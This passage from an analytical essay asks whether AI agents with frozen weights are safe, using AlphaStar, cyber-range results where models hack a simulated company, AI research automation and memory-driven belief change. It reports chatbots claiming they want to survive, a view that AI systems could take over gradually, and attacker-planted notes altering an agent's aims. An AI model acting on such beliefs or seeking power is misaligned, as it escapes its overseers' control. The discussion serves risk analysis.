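### Slow learners and quick harms

Yarrow Bouchard, a critic of predictions that AGI is near, made an argument in late 2025 that could support this version. Bouchard argues that general intelligence is the ability to learn quickly from little experience, and that a large collection of fixed skills learned slowly does not qualify. The main example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. It first imitated human players, then practiced against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years to reach Grandmaster level. For comparison, Bouchard makes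 an assumption that greatly favors AlphaStar, which is that a human professional needs 35 years at 16 hours a day, or about 23 years of continuous play. By that estimate, people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster.

Bouchard doubts that developers can make up the difference with more computing power and data. Many skills have left few records to train on. For example, therapy sessions and most important negotiations are private. Bouchard also thinks that a system that cannot adapt to change from a few examples could not do research as people do, and has put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below one in a thousand.

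A reader could infer from either Bouchard or Byrnes that frozen models are safe, but neither claims this. Bouchard was writing about when AGI will arrive and whether investors have overvalued AI companies. Byrnes's sealed data center example suggests that open-ended growth in knowledge, and perhaps in power, needs a system that really learns, but he allows that language models might still lead to superintelligence.

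Some of Bouchard's evidence is out of date. In 2025 Bouchard asked why language models had never produced a correct new idea in any scientific field, but they have since produced several in mathematics. The comparison with AlphaStar is based on its 60,000 years of training. That training happened before release, so human opponents faced a player that was already a Grandmaster. In February 2026 Amodei told Patel that learning in training is unlike learning over one lifetime, but that "once you learn all those skills, you have them." Current models learn much faster within the context window than in training. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra's result on the ARC-AGI-3 games as effectively human parity.

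Bouchard's point that humans can study an opponent that never changes is harder to answer. Bouchard thinks a match of five games in one sitting favors the machine, but a hundred games over a month would favor the human. Some top StarCraft players suspected that AlphaStar's win rate stopped rising because the few hundred Grandmasters in each region kept meeting it and learned how to beat it.

How much a frozen agent's inability to learn protects its targets depends on how quickly they learn from its attacks. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of success each time it attacks a different company, and one success is enough. If nobody learns from the failures, the chance of at least one success is about 64% after 20 attacks (1 − 0.95^20) and 95% after 60. If the companies learn enough to halve the agent's chance per attack after every 20 attacks, its total chance levels off at about 87%, however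 many times it attacks. If they halve it after every attack, the total never exceeds 10%. The agent's inability to learn offers much protection only in the last case.

Step 4 is therefore more plausible for harms that take years, such as gradually gaining control of institutions whose members can notice and respond. It is weak for harms that are over before anyone can adapt. Even over years, an agent with frozen weights can record which approaches failed and try others. Agents can also share their notes, so what one finds out can reach thousands of copies without any change to their weights.

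### Breaking into a simulated company

The best evidence about quick harms comes from computer security. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models on *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks that an attacker tries to take over. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that imitated an attack on a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges. In December, its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two models had completed the hardest one.

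Zero Energy imitates a larger company's network with stronger security. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. In earlier ranges, the builders had planted a weak path for the models to find. This time, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to test whether a model could discover and exploit a path on its own in a network where none had been planted.

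| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. If the true success rate were 78%, 12 successes out of 12 would happen only about one time in 20, so the rate under these conditions is probably higher. The figure for GPT-6 Astra excludes any runs that did not finish.

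The conditions favored the models. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the simulation had no security team watching for intruders and that a setup error gave the models a head start. It concludes that the result does not mean a user of the public version could get it to hack into a real company.

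Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model averaged a 100% success rate both in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting flaws, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In *evasion*, which presumably means avoiding detection, GPT-6 Astra managed only 52% and the older model 51%, so a security team might have made a real difference. Irregular thought GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but found that it could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

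The weights almost certainly did not change during AISI's tests. Outside testers normally receive a finished model, and each of the 12 runs was a fresh attempt by the same pre-release version, which AISI tested over four days in November. Under the three-run test, a model that succeeds without extra documents already had what it needed. The Astra models therefore either had these skills when testing began or could assemble them within a single job.

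The models at least had to combine skills in new ways, since nobody had prepared a route for them, and they probably did original security research too. Constantin reports that AISI found the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. But they did not have to invent a kind of skill that no human expert has. An expert who breaks into an unfamiliar network also learns a lot about it while using skills from earlier work.

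GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is the best evidence here for step 4. Some ability that the range required was apparently missing from its weights, or too unreliable to be useful. Giving Sol an expert's notes on the network would show whether it lacked information or skill. If it lacked skill, a frozen Sol would never have beaten Zero Energy, no matter how long it kept notes. But someone with harmful aims would not have had to wait for Sol to learn, because a model with the skill came out within months.

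Under OpenAI's safety rules, a model can count as dangerous without learning during use. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a novel kind of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. Both require results that are new to the world, and a model with fixed weights could achieve either. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra this rating at its launch, and AISI said its own results supported the rating for both Astra models.

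### Harms that need hands

Laboratory work is a better case for step 4. Training on text gives an AI agent only descriptions of the feel and timing that laboratory work involves, and to make a biological weapon, the agent would need a person or a machine to carry out its instructions. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, novices with AI finished the core tasks no more often than novices without it. This suggests that instructions from the models of mid-2025 did little to make up for a helper's inexperience.

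In such a case, though, it is the helper who lacks the skill, and the helper can practice, as the novices in that trial did when they learned to grow human cells. An agent working with someone who already had laboratory training would not face this obstacle. For harms of this kind, the agent's frozen weights matter less than who is willing to work for it and whether anyone notices.

### Whether an agent can improve AI itself

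A frozen agent could also get around its limits by building a better model. AI companies already use their models to help develop the next ones. AISI's *Technical primer* from November 2026 describes agents that write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects propose and test ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. If AI took over those tasks too, each generation of models could build the next without human involvement, which researchers call *recursive self-improvement*.

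In this scenario, no model gains skills after release, but skills accumulate from one model to the next, much as human knowledge has grown over generations although every person starts from nothing. One participant in an online debate about continual learning asks readers to imagine a million copies of a future Claude, each collecting a week of experience that helps train their successor a month later. Together, the copies would collect more than 19,000 years of experience. Many would learn the same things, so the useful total would be far smaller, but it could still exceed what any one person learns in a lifetime.

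The plan depends on how well agents can do research. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that generates ideas, writes code, runs experiments, analyzes the data, and writes and reviews the paper, all by itself. One of its papers passed the first round of peer review for a workshop at a major machine learning conference. The workshop accepts 70% of submissions, so this is a low bar. Still, the system linked many separate abilities into one long project, which clearly counts as a new combination.

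*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports the results of a much harder test by Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had to invent a new way to train a finished model further, with 3,000 hours of computing time on a specialized AI chip and no internet access. The researchers compared the models' methods with self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Human researchers had published SDPO too recently for either model to have seen it.

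Neither Sol's method nor Fable 5's came close to matching SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it also made training much slower, and part of the gain came from rerunning nearly identical experiments until one scored well by chance. After correcting for both, Owen and Bye estimate 15%, and they think Sol got even that by copying earlier methods it had access to. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

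Owen and Bye then tested whether the models had only been missing the idea. They reran Fable 5 with the text of the SDPO paper, a setup very close to the second run of the three-run test. They also tried GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the paper in training and showed signs of having memorized it. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning where the method came from. Fable 5.1 started implementing SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. No model matched the original paper's score, and Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is still a bottleneck, as well as having them.

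So a lack of skill seems to have partly limited performance on this task. The agents trained other models during the test, but their own weights presumably did not change, and having the paper was not enough. However, published papers often omit details that their authors worked out by trial and error, so a better document might have brought the models closer. Memorizing a paper is also different from practicing the method. As in the experiments by Tang and colleagues, training on a text may have given the newer models knowledge that they could not fully use.

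Other evidence points to faster progress. In a contest to train an image-recognition network as quickly as possible, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly shortened the training schedule of an existing solution, for example from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75. According to *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, Anthropic's newer Fable introduced ideas of its own. Runs in the contest are short, so an agent gets quick and exact feedback, whereas each idea in Epoch AI's task took a long experiment to check. An agent that looks like a capable researcher when feedback is quick may look like a poor one when it is slow.

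The companies can speed up without fully independent AI researchers, however. In February 2026 Amodei told Patel that programming models made Anthropic's work perhaps 15 to 20% faster overall, up from about 5% six months earlier. In November the independent evaluator METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR thought AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. The two estimates measure different things, so they do not show that AI's effect grew fivefold. METR's figure is compatible with Epoch AI's, since an agent that cannot complete a research project alone can still save human researchers a lot of time.

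For step 4, this means the ability to improve AI without people still seems to depend on skills that the models of autumn 2026 did not reliably have. Models are more likely to get those skills from the next round of training than from their own notes. An agent that relied on this route would also need a great deal of computing power and either its developer's cooperation or a way to avoid notice. These obstacles have little to do with whether the agent's own weights can change.

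### Power without continual learning

Amodei told Patel that AI might not need continual learning to be dangerous. He said AI could reach markets worth trillions of dollars a year without it, and that "maybe all of the national security implications" and the safety implications he had written about could come without it too. He thought broad training and in-context learning might already be enough.

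Amodei was replying to Patel, who had said that new employees are often not very useful for the first few months, and who doubted that AI would bring huge changes to the world unless it could learn on the job. Both may be right, because Patel's doubt was about work in the economy. An attacker does not have to learn one firm's habits and can mostly look up or test what it needs to know about its target.

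One participant in an online discussion goes further than Amodei, claiming that future systems trained in today's way, with reinforcement learning on top of language models, would be "in an excellent position for a takeover" even without continual learning. The takeover might even be mostly peaceful, with people gradually handing over control. The same person thinks it somewhat plausible that developers could keep such systems relatively well behaved, and worries more about a sudden breakthrough in learning that nobody understands.

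This is a judgment about systems more capable than today's, and no experiment supports it. But it identifies a weakness in the inference from Byrnes. Even if a century of progress in a sealed data center requires real learning, AI systems may not need that much progress to gain power over people. A group can take control of a country with knowledge that its opponents also have, if it acts faster, coordinates better or has more members. Copies of a frozen model can work around the clock, and a company can run as many as it has chips for.

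People would adapt over the years of a gradual takeover, as the StarCraft players did. Whether they adapted enough would depend partly on whether they realized they were in a contest. The Grandmasters knew they were competing against AlphaStar, but a company that gives an AI system more responsibility each year may see only a series of sensible business decisions.

### New beliefs in place of new skills

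An agent can also become dangerous without becoming more capable, because what it does depends on what it believes. Seth Herd, an AI safety researcher, makes this argument in his 2025 essay *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*. (*Alignment* is the degree to which an AI system's goals and behavior match what people intended.) Most new beliefs just help an agent do its work. For example, an office agent that learns which folder a report belongs in will file the next one correctly. Other beliefs change what the agent has to do to achieve its existing aims.

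Herd gives the example of an agent trained to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people. If the agent concludes that "people" includes some animals or AI systems, and saves that conclusion to its store, the wording of its aims stays the same, but it will treat a request to shut down another AI system quite differently. Humans change in this way too. Some children become vegetarians soon after they learn where meat comes from, and others discover that lying can get them what they want.

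In this example, the agent gains a single sentence, which counts as information under the definitions used here. The sentence could come from the agent's own reflection, another agent or an attacker's hidden instructions, and it would return whenever the software retrieved the note. Step 4 leaves out this possibility because it covers only what an agent is able to do. A model that can break into a network may never attack a real company as long as it believes that doing so is wrong or that it has no reason to. A change in that belief could remove the restraint without improving any of the model's skills.

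Herd calls the evidence early and noisy. Some chatbots told users that they were self-aware and wanted to survive, and people suspected that ChatGPT's memory feature encouraged this. Long conversations between several models reportedly drifted into radical statements, including plans for a revolution. Herd had not tried to reproduce these reports, and chatbots can make such statements without acting on them. To test the idea, Herd proposed giving agents a memory store in a text-based virtual world and observing how their beliefs and behavior develop.

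Herd knew of no agent at the time that directed its own long-term memory in this way, and attributed this largely to agents not being competent enough to do it well. Programming agents now routinely write their own notes and skill files. The obstacle Herd described has mostly gone, but the alignment problem remains. The owner of a text store can at least read it and delete a bad entry, if somebody checks before the agent acts on it.

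### Keeping the weights frozen on purpose

The better safety argument for frozen weights is that they make an agent easier to predict. Amodei made this argument in a second interview in February 2026, when the columnist Ross Douthat asked him how stable the alignment of millions of interacting agents could be. He replied that today's agents all have the same fixed weights, so although they meet a huge variety of situations and many things can go wrong, it is as if the same person were in all of them. He said this was one of the things that had made alignment easier so far, and that learning on the job would bring new problems.

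Amodei then suggested that AI companies might make their systems safe partly by not giving them continual learning. He doubted that it was strictly needed, and thought an international agreement to rule out one path of development might have some chance, although he was very skeptical. The proposal is consistent with his remark to Patel that the dangers may arrive without continual learning, because even a powerful system is easier to test if its behavior doesn't change every day.

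The effect of such an agreement would depend on what it covered. If it only prohibited weight updates after release, regulators could rely more on a single round of tests for skills that are new to the model, since those skills would change only with a new release. Agents would still combine the abilities they had, learn about their targets and adopt new beliefs from their notes. A stricter agreement could also limit memory stores, for example by requiring an agent to begin every job with an empty one. Companies would resist this far more strongly, because their programming agents already depend on notes to finish long jobs.
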